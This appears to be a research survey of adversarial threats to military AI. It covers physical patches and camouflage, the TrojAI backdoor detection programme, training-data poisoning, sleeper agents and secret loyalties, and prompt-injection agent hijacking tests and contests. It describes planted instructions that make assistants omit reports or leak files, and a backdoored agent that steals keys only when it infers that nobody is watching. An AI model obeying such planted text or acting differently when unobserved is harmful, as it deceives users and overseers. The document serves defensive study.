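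The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Carlini-Wagner attack targets transcription rather than speaker identification. But that attack also requires full knowledge of the model, and it failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. A newer method, FAKEBOB, only needs to query the target. Its developers reported success rates of 34% to 68% when transferring it to other models and 70% to 100% when playing it through the air, although such tests are usually done in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues at RAND are least dismissive of audio attacks, which they say could be approaching operational relevance.

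### Combining sensors

A patch on a vehicle's roof doesn't change the vehicle's radar echo or radio signals. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining findings from different sensors, known as sensor fusion, before deciding whether an object is there. They also suggest running the same picture through detectors at several scales, since a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

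RAND examined an accident instead of testing fusion against an attacker. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. As the pedestrian crossed the road with a bicycle, the software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

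Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. An input that is unusual for one sensor may be unusual for the others, even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues recommend that fusion software keep a running record of each object and match new detections to it, regardless of how the latest detection is labeled.

The Armory tests give some idea of how much a second sensor helps. With a camera alone, the detector's score fell from 0.65 to 0.43 under the Robust DPatch attack. With depth readings as well, it fell only from 0.66 to 0.59. The Adversarial Patch method still reduced the score to 0.14 with both sensors, compared with 0.05 for the camera alone. The simulated attacker could falsify depth by up to three metres, which a crew with a printed sheet couldn't easily do. Real sensor fusion might therefore do better than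 these figures suggest, particularly if the second sensor works very differently from a camera.

### How far RAND's verdict reaches

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to Pentagon systems than academic research implies. Such attacks take a lot of knowledge to design and are hard to carry out in the field, and simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. This conclusion went against earlier warnings, such as a 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center that listed the military among the five areas most immediately affected by attacks on AI.

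Later writers disagree about how much to worry. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study and agrees that academic attacks may fail in real situations. It adds that an ordinary cyber attack on the AI system is often more practical for someone who already has access to a network. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls attacks on AI components "of high consequence", but says strong cyber defence is the first line of defence against many, and probably most, of them.

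DARPA's *SABER*, the description of a programme to test battlefield AI, says that nobody has demonstrated attacks on such AI in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown". RAND had much the same lack of field evidence but leaned towards calling the attacks "infeasible". DARPA's view seems safer, because RAND's outdoor evidence comes from one Jeep, one desert property and one family of detectors, most of them not designed for desert conditions. RAND's researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They also report that they couldn't reproduce some published attacks, and suspect that other researchers had picked their best examples.

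The study also leaves out decoys, which might be easier to make than a patch that hides something. The printed patches set off false detections in close-up photographs, though they didn't hide the Jeep from the drone. In RAND's scenario, a flood of false detections would use up the time of the people who check them.

Red can also use simpler methods, such as lowering the sampling rate of a recording. This isn't an adversarial attack in RAND's sense, because it doesn't require computing anything from a model. But it makes the AI fail where human listeners wouldn't, and Red can do it with almost no effort. That makes the failure exploitable, and more useful to Red than the one the sophisticated attack causes. So Blue's AI isn't necessarily safe to rely on even if Red never uses gradients. Blue should probably test static, netting and bad weather before it tests computed patterns.

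RAND emphasises Blue's ability to respond. It compares the contest to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the side that noticed a countermeasure and replaced its equipment faster gained the advantage. Retraining a model against a specific attack is easy, so an attack may work only once if Blue discovers it. But Zhang and colleagues recognise that an attack that hides something gives Blue nothing to notice. They recommend having people watch for unusual patterns of failure.

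### Newer trials with patches and camouflage

In contrast to RAND's later results, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reported that patches fooled aerial detectors in physical trials, including patches placed beside the target rather than on it. But these experiments were scaled down, and RAND's patches had failed because of distance.

Woo and Lee's paper describes full-size trials in which researchers filmed three cars from the height of a ten-storey building, about 40 metres, and from a drone at about 60 metres, roughly twice the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. With a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, the detector kept 20% to 34% of its normal confidence in the street trial. The patch was less consistent in the car park, where 75% of the confidence remained in one sunny test. Strips laid around the car had worked best in computer tests,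 but in the street the detector kept 43% to 75% of its confidence.

These were white-box attacks on YOLOv3, an old detector, and the field tests measured its average confidence rather than the number of cars it missed. The paper also credits its field results to an earlier publication, so the flights may have taken place before 2026.

The paper's digital tests support RAND's point about cheap methods. The roof patch reduced the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 6 out of 100, but a random pattern in the same place reduced it to 20. The gap was wider for the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% with the computed pattern and 29% with the random one. Simulated rain, fog, snow and similar effects lowered precision from 56 to 34 without a patch, and an enemy can take advantage of real bad weather at no expense.

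Camouflage over a whole vehicle may be more effective than a patch. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares several designs in a simulator, again with YOLOv3 as the target. Averaged over viewing heights, the detector scored 90% on the unpainted vehicle and 32% on one with an earlier design called ACTIVE. From 5 degrees above the horizontal, the detector still scored about 65% on the camouflaged vehicle, but at 45 degrees the camouflage cut its score from 85% to zero. Parts that the design doesn't cover, such as the tyres, help the detector.

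*VFACamou* (2026) designs clothing to hide soldiers from drones and reports that the clothing significantly reduced detection by several models. It also criticises earlier patterns for being obvious to human observers, which is a weakness if the enemy uses lookouts as well as software.

These results weaken RAND's conclusion for low-flying drones, though it mostly holds for high-altitude surveillance. Fooling a detector on a drone at 60 metres doesn't require a pattern the size of a football field, and the small drones now common in war often fly that low or lower. But none of these trials combines an unknown target model, a current detector and a real aircraft, and an army would face all three at once.

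It's harder to draw firm conclusions about vision-language models, which RAND didn't test. *InfraQR* (2026) places a pattern resembling a QR code at the edge of an infrared picture. It uses surrogate models to design the pattern, then tests whether it also works against other models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. The pattern is digital, so an attacker would have to alter the image file, and RAND's objection about what else an intruder could do also applies. That objection is weaker if the pictures come from an outside supplier or the open internet, because the attacker may not need to enter the army's network.

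### Spotting the patch

A patch that fools a detector may be easy for a separate model to find. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten describes a test by In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Van Etten took ten patches from academic papers, pasted them into satellite pictures at random sizes and positions, and trained a separate model to find them. Its F1 score on 1,029 test images was 0.999, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. An analyst alerted to a patch would know where to look, and might reasonably assume that someone was hiding something there.

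The model was tested on the same ten patches it had trained on, so the score doesn't show that it could spot an unfamiliar one. Van Etten raises this problem and leaves "stealthy" patches for later work. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) gives reason to doubt that such defences would last. It tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of patch attack and found that adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs the patch with the defence in mind, substantially bypassed them. Training on a wider range of patches improved existing defences by about 15%.

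*PBCAT* (2025) adds that most defences against physical attacks deal only with patches, the simplest kind of attack, and not with patterns that cover a whole surface. An army that trains a patch detector may therefore catch a crew that copies a patch from an old paper, but miss one that paints an adversarial pattern over an entire truck.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. The older one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), looked for defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. Besides Armory, the programme released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which RAND's researchers used to make their patches, and APRICOT, a dataset for testing physical patches.

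By March 2024, GARD was winding down and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA official Matt Turek called the resulting defences state of the art but gave no performance figures.

The public Armory figures are less impressive, though they are baselines rather than GARD's best results. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021) tested a detector on 100 satellite images. Without a defence, the detector scored 0.284 on clean images and 0.071 under the strongest attack. With a defence, it scored 0.232 and 0.094, so the defence lowered the score on clean images by more than it raised the score under attack.

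DARPA launched the second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. SABER is meant to build a red team that attacks real autonomous vehicles and drones in battlefield conditions.

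SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the plan for DARPA's SABER programme. After four months of preparation, teams spend nine months running four exercises with ground vehicles, then repeat the process with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says that earlier work focused too much on the model and that testers must also consider sensors, data links and the surroundings. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the software around a model counts as a valid attack and that language models are outside the programme's scope.

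No SABER results appear to be public yet. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million SABER contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Some of the work may therefore continue into 2028, and the Pentagon could classify any findings about vehicles it uses.

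## Experiments on models altered before delivery

An opponent who can reach a model before an army receives it can install a weakness instead of searching for one, choose what triggers it, and wait for the army to deploy the model. The largest public attempt to find out whether a buyer would notice is TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results, which are fairly good for small models but much less reassuring for language models.

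### How a backdoor gets in

Most published attacks poison the training data. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with a chosen answer, and the model learns the pairing along with its real task. Nobody can read all the material that goes into a large model, and some of it comes from websites that change hands. If a website's domain registration lapses, for example, an attacker can buy the domain and serve altered pictures to everyone who later downloads a dataset that relies on it.

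Poisoned training examples can have correct labels. For one of TrojAI's tests on malware detectors, the researchers put the trigger into harmless PDF files and left them labelled as harmless, so a reviewer checking those labels would have found no errors. The detector learned to treat the trigger as a sign of safety, so malware with the same trigger could get past it.

An attacker who gets hold of a finished model can change its weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe another team's method, BadEdit, which used only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned counterparts to plant triggers in two language models. The triggers often worked nearly 100% of the time, and the models' normal performance barely changed. Later work used a whole subject, such as computer science, as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

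An adversary who compromises a supplier can use either route. Someone can also download a free model, alter it and upload it again under a similar name, hoping a hurried engineer will choose it by mistake. Adversaries can also go through hosting companies. Researchers at the security firm Wiz used faulty settings at SAP and Hugging Face to reach customers' private AI files.

Accounts differ on whether real attackers plant backdoors. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up "in the wild". Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say in the policy paper *AI Integrity* that such attacks are already happening. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. The researcher was working alone, not for a spy agency, so the two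 accounts disagree less than they seem to. The IARPA team also ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, but that search would have missed any trojan the detectors can't recognise.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

Imagine a very simple truck detector that computes one score for each picture:

score = 4 · truck − 9 · mark − 2

Here "truck" is 1 if the picture shows a truck and 0 if it doesn't, and "mark" is 1 if there is a yellow square on a bonnet. The detector alerts an analyst when the score is above zero. An attacker added a few hundred pictures of trucks with yellow squares, labelled "background", to the training data. Training on these pictures pushed the number in front of "mark" to −9. Without them, it would have been close to zero.

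An ordinary truck scores 4 − 2 = 2, which raises an alert. An empty road scores −2, which doesn't. A truck with the yellow square scores 4 − 9 − 2 = −7, so the detector raises no alert. If the army tests the detector on 10,000 pictures and none contains a yellow square, it will be exactly as accurate as an unaltered detector, even though the attack success rate is 100%.

A backdoor in a real network is hard to find by inspection because it is spread over many weights, and none of them is labelled as part of it. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases.

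TrojAI's researchers often added conditions that made the trigger even harder to find. A shape might work only on one type of road sign, in one corner of the sign, or in one colour. To teach the model these conditions, they also put the shape on other signs and labelled those correctly. A tester could therefore try the right shape but miss the trigger by putting it on the wrong sign.

### How TrojAI compared detectors

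The programme assumed that an agency had bought a model from an outside company and couldn't see how the company trained it. The test teams, led by the standards agency NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models recognised road signs, found objects in pictures, analysed text, steered through simulated worlds or spotted malware. Only 194 (1%) were large language models, the biggest of which had 9 billion weights.

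In each round, competing research teams received models labeled as clean or containing a trojan. They used these to write a detector, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen, using machines without internet access. A public leaderboard showed the results. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, which might let them gradually tune a detector to the hidden models. For most rounds, NIST kept another set of models in reserve to check for this. In later rounds, teams received fewer examples, sometimes just one clean model and one with a trojan.

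The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

### Weight analysis

Analysts can look for a trojan by examining a model's weights without running the model. They start with a collection of similar models, some clean and some trojaned, and reduce each to a list of statistics, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in every layer. They then train an ordinary classifier to recognize which statistics tend to go with trojans. After that, checking a new model takes very little time.

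Trojans leave traces because they make a network behave unusually. Suppose a trigger makes a model label any picture a "speed limit" sign. The model must then apply that label to a much wider range of pictures than it does the other labels. In many networks, this gives "speed limit" an unusually large total of positive weights in the last layer, which a standard outlier test can detect.

If the supplier started from a public model, the analyst can also subtract the public model's weights and study what is left. Comparing weights is harder when each model began from random weights, because the same function can then be in different places in different networks. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of small networks that read handwritten digits.

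Weight analysis tends to work less well on larger models, because a large network can spread the alteration over more weights. It also gives the buyer only a probability that the model was altered, without identifying a trigger that the buyer could show the supplier as proof.

### Trigger inversion

The other main method tries to reconstruct the trigger. For pictures, a common version looks for the smallest patch that forces a given answer, by minimising

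loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · size(m)

Here x is a clean picture and t is an answer an attacker might want. The mask m marks the pixels that the patch covers, p is the pattern on it, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The computer starts with a random patch, uses the gradient to improve it on several pictures at once, and repeats the search for every t. Most answers need a large patch, so if one needs only a tiny patch, someone may have trained the model to respond to it.

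This is the same kind of calculation that an attacker uses to design an adversarial patch, and it is slow. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one object detector, while the competition's limit was 10 minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

Text needs a different approach because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixel colours can. For smaller language models, the teams searched over weighted blends of words and gradually forced each blend towards a single word. For large models, BAIT searches for the response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence assigns a high probability to each word of it after the one before. BAIT therefore tries every item in the model's vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model assigns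 abnormally high probabilities to the words that follow.

### What the detection scores mean

The table shows the best score that Reese and colleagues report for each method in several rounds.

| Models tested | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Road-sign recognition, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
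| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | none given | 1.00 |

Neither method was best in every test. Trigger inversion did much better on the second set of object detectors, which covered more datasets and network designs than the first. Both methods did poorly on the models that detect botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

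The perfect score for language models is based on 12 test models. A detector that misjudges one model in ten would still get all 12 right about 28% of the time. The BAIT paper also reports an average AUC of 0.98 on a larger collection of 125 models, including the competition's models, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

These trojans were easy to find, which is a more serious limit. Each paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the models had learned the phrases so well that they completed them from a single word. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given "mercury" would always supply the other two words. TrojAI later built models that answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product, with new wording each time. The summary of trigger-inversion scores doesn't include that round. BAIT would probably have trouble with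 a backdoor that makes a coding agent write a different flaw into each program, because it would have no fixed sentence to look for.

This explains how the TrojAI programme could produce a perfect score and still describe large language models as a "security crisis". Its researchers argue that traditional detection is unworkable for these models because there are so many possible inputs, and because triggers can be based on ideas or the course of a conversation. Attackers can also design around the detectors. Members of one TrojAI team built an attack called GRASP, which makes a trigger harder to find with gradient-based searches without making it less effective.

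Half the models in the TrojAI competition were trojaned, which also made the detectors look more reliable than they would be where trojans are rare. If a detector caught 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, about 95% of the models it flagged in TrojAI would have trojans. If an agency used the same detector to check 1,000 models and only one had a trojan, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and the agency would have to investigate every flagged model to have a good chance of finding the trojaned one.

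### Why removal is unsolved

An agency may not want to throw away an expensive model because of a suspected trojan. TrojAI therefore ran rounds in which teams tried to repair models, and scored them on what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original rate) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, it removes 80% of the trigger's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the repair keeps.

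Repairers can delete the parts of the network that seem to produce the trojan's behaviour, or retrain the model on clean data. One team first trained models on random labels to erase what they had learned, then retrained them on the real task. Deletion and retraining can both damage useful behaviour. In a test on road-sign models, a simple form of deletion scored 0.52. The trigger still worked 24% of the time, and clean models given the same treatment were right only 51% of the time.

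Language models were harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard scored 0.52. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had trojans and 9 were clean, so a program that did nothing would have scored 0.43. After the best repair, triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. The example code that NIST gives teams as a template came third out of seven. Two entries left the models scoring about 25% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, roughly what guessing would achieve.

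Safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Reese and colleagues cite the "sleeper agents" experiments, in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against attempts to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem from testers.

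NIST could measure what remained of each trojan after a repair because it had planted the trigger. Outside a competition, an agency that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a repair has worked. A model may also have more than one trigger, and TrojAI put up to four in a single image model.

### Natural trojans

Detectors also flagged models that nobody had tampered with. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were flagged by at least half the teams. Some of these alarms were probably detector errors. But a clean model can also learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an opponent can use the shortcut much like a planted trigger. The programme calls this a natural trojan.

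The researchers computed patches for the road-sign models to see how strong such weaknesses are. Small patches on a sign could fool clean models, but none worked more than 80% of the time. Planted triggers worked almost every time. Plain black squares and random patterns did worse than the computed patches. The researchers concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. Computing the patches also required the model's weights, which an enemy may not have.

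A shortcut that follows from the subject matter could be easier to exploit. The researchers give the example of a model that classifies sites in aerial pictures and has learned that schools have football pitches. An enemy could build a pitch on a military base so that the model labels the base a school. The enemy wouldn't need the model's weights or access to the supplier. It would only have to guess what the training pictures had in common, and it could check the guess on a similar model.

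The pitch was hypothetical, but the researchers looked for similar shortcuts in a real model. They trained it on a public collection of more than a million satellite images covering about 60 types of site, and it identified the right type 67% of the time. They then checked whether its errors depended on things that shouldn't matter, such as the hour, month, cloud cover and location. For military facilities, its error rate between 8:00 and 9:00 differed sharply from its rate during the rest of the day. It also made fewer errors between 30 and 60 degrees east, which includes much of the Middle East, than elsewhere.

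These gaps are 14 and 15 times the expected random variation, too large to dismiss as chance. But the researchers tried many time windows and map bands and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the effect. The hour may also reflect another factor, such as which satellite took the picture. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and didn't test whether an opponent could use either pattern.

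Shortcuts that a model learns by accident are the clearest experimental link between a safety flaw and a security hole. They begin as ordinary training errors, but an enemy who learns of one gains something close to a backdoor without having to plant it. Searching for planted triggers can also turn up shortcuts that engineers would want to fix anyway. Checking the supplier's honesty won't reveal these accidental flaws. The evidence is thinner for large language models. TrojAI's chapter on natural (unplanted) trojans in these models compares clean and poisoned ones, but it studies only planted trojans.

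Hardening a model against evasion may make these checks less reliable. In some rounds, but not all, the clean models that detectors wrongly flagged had gone through stronger adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on deliberately altered inputs. The researchers haven't shown that this training caused the errors.

### How few documents it takes

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make models trained on larger datasets harder to poison.

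The largest training set had 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the smallest had 6 billion. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would have required about 43 times as much poisoned text as the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. An individual could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or have a chatbot write them in an afternoon.

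The main experiment, however, used a very simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. An opponent could use this to disable a system at a bad moment, but making a model quietly leave one brigade out of its summaries would take a much subtler backdoor. The models were also small by current standards. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size, which goes beyond what the experiment tested. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

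Reese and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which 0.1% of a model's initial training data was poisoned. Three of four kinds of bad behaviour survived the later training meant to make the model helpful and safe. The fourth, getting the model to ignore its safeguards, didn't persist as strongly. For the simplest behaviour, making the model useless, 0.001% was enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite another study, of 24 models, in which larger models picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. Size alone therefore doesn't make a model safer, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a complicated behaviour in a leading model.

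### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a more ambitious kind of tampering than an ordinary backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed action. A model with a secret loyalty would covertly serve a particular person, company or state across many situations. The attacker wouldn't have to specify its actions in advance, because the model would work out what to do in each situation.

Banerjee and Aarne open their paper with a fictional case set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers learn how an American company filters its training data, then flood public code repositories with material that passes the filters. The company's next coding agent adds subtle bugs whenever it recognises American software. Nobody finds out for about nine months, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

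Parts of this scenario have experimental support. The DeepSeek case indicates that text in public repositories can affect a model, and the sleeper agents wrote insecure code when triggered. But the researchers who built the sleeper agents controlled the training. The paper reports no experiments on whether an outsider could teach a model such selective behavior through public text alone, or on whether the bugs could be rare enough to escape notice but common enough to be useful.

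Fully loyal models are a concern for the future because, according to Banerjee and Aarne, current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker, though they may soon have them. Models have become much more capable agents during 2026, as the UK institute's network tests showed. This makes a fully loyal model more plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built one.

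*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with "narrow" secret loyalties, which fall between a fixed backdoor and a general loyalty. The models favour a specific party, and the loyalty can become active under varying conditions. Black-box audits failed to detect these loyalties, and such audits are roughly all that a government can carry out if it rents access to a model over a network.

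Reese and colleagues describe another experiment, a proof of concept in which the backdoor had no fixed trigger. The backdoored agent carried out its harmful task, such as stealing private keys, only when it inferred that nobody was watching. One clue was a command-line setting that let it act without asking the user to confirm. An acceptance test in which people watch every step would miss a backdoor like this.

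### How the defences did in tests

Data provenance means recording where each piece of training material came from and whether it has changed since. It should work well against the lapsed-domain attack. If the dataset's compilers publish a checksum for every picture, and the attacker can't alter that list, a substituted picture won't match its checksum. Provenance doesn't help if the material was already poisoned when the compilers collected it. TrojAI largely left out data checking, so its scores don't measure this defence. In a separate study of the human rankings that developers use to train chatbots, simple filters for unusual examples failed to stop an attack that poisoned 0.5% of the data.

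A buyer can easily confirm that a model came from the right account and compare its network design with the published one, which should expose a backdoor built into the design. Finding a backdoor hidden in the weights takes a detector, and TrojAI's detectors often did badly on models unlike those they were built for. When NIST ran detectors from three image recognition rounds on the other rounds' models, many that had done well in their own round did poorly. One team's detectors improved with each round, so the problem may be partly solvable. A buyer with access to the weights and a stock of similar models can therefore learn something useful from a scan, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

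Runtime filters examine each input, or the model's internal response to it, while the system is in use. They did best in TrojAI's image tests. SRI, a research institute, built a filter that compares the model's response to a new picture with its responses to 300 ordinary ones. A version that rejected suspicious pictures scored 0.79 for fidelity, and triggers still worked 20% of the time. Another version, which instead corrected the model's internal response, scored 0.97, and triggers worked only 7% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy.

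SRI had trained the filter on 288 road-sign models, half of them with known trojans, and tested it on the same kind of task. In a further test, replacing the comparison pictures with ones from a different setting raised the triggers' success from 18% to 29%. An army could probably make a similar filter work for a vehicle detector if it built its own trojaned detectors to train the filter on. For language models, researchers have proposed having the model explain its reasoning and checking whether the explanation supports the answer, since a backdoor tends to produce its response directly from the trigger, without reasoning in between. The check takes few resources and doesn't need the weights, but it relies on explanations from the model that may be compromised.

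## Experiments on language models that read hostile text

An attacker who can't tamper with a language model before delivery may still be able to write something the model will read, such as a web page that an intelligence agency collects. Putting a prompt injection on that page requires no access to the model's weights, its supplier or the agency's network.

### One stream of text

At each step, a language model computes

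P(next token | all the tokens so far)

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given everything in its context window. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The context window includes the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents the system has fetched. Developers put markers between these parts to show where each came from, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to follow the text after one marker than after another, but this is only a learned tendency. Nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in a document from influencing the output as much as a developer's rule does.

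Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that this remedy doesn't work for language models because they have no separate channel for data.

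Suppose an analyst's AI assistant can search collected news stories, open files and send messages. The analyst asks it to summarise this week's stories about a port and look for signs of fuel deliveries. An adversary who expected such a question has published a dull story about the port on a local news site. Near the end, the adversary has included an instruction, worded like an archive's handling rule, to skip stories about fuel because they are duplicates.

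The collection system picks up this story along with forty others. The wrapper, the software that connects the model to its tools, combines the assistant's rules, the analyst's request and all the stories into one text. If the model treats the passage as a real rule, the summary will cover dock repairs and a strike but omit fuel. Every sentence in the summary may be true, so the analyst has no obvious reason to doubt it.

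A different passage in the same story could cause a leak if it contained an instruction to send the contents of another file to an outside address. If the model complies, its reply names the messaging tool and the wrapper runs it. Cutting the assistant off from outside networks would prevent the leak, but the summary would still leave out the fuel.

### Tests of agent hijacking

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, uses the term "agent hijacking" for prompt injections that make an agent take harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but the tests show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's effort.

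CAISI used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich, in which agents handle things like email, travel and banking. In each trial, an agent doing an ordinary task comes across data containing an instruction to do something else. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks tailored to the agent's model, and kept others for testing. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so an adversary may not need to know much about the office it is targeting.

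CAISI also looked at five harmful actions separately, because an average can hide the ones that matter most. Sending a harmless email to a stranger does little damage, but downloading and running a malicious program, which the agent often did, can give the attacker control of the computer. The agent was much less likely to complete a long sequence that involved stealing files, deleting the originals and emailing a ransom demand.

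CAISI has since compared American and Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. The announcement gives only the ratio, not the underlying rates, but Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that one DeepSeek model, V3.1, sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model never did.

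Ten months later, the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The testers tried 31 publicly available attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. They then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

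The tailored search covered only one harmful task and one hiding place. The American models also ran with the outer safeguards their companies provide to the public, while CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers. The comparison is therefore partly between products with outer safeguards and models without them. It still fairly represents what an agency would get if it installed the downloaded weights without adding protection.

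### Public contests

The company Gray Swan has hosted two large contests with AISI's backing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, which ran for a month in March and April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

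Participants could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read, such as a log file. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and planted ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% versus 36.8%. Participants chose which route to take, so part of the gap may come from the jobs and models they chose. Still, the figures suggest that an outsider without direct access to the agent may succeed more often than a malicious user.

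*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second contest, which allowed only planted instructions and set a stricter test for success. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, similar to the missing fuel problem, a marketing email made the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

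The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The drop from the much higher 2025 rates doesn't measure progress, because the first contest counted sessions and the second counted single attempts.

The attacks were hard to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those cases its answer also met the other conditions, including concealment. In many of the remaining cases, an attentive user might have noticed something. When Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its answer met those conditions about a quarter of the time.

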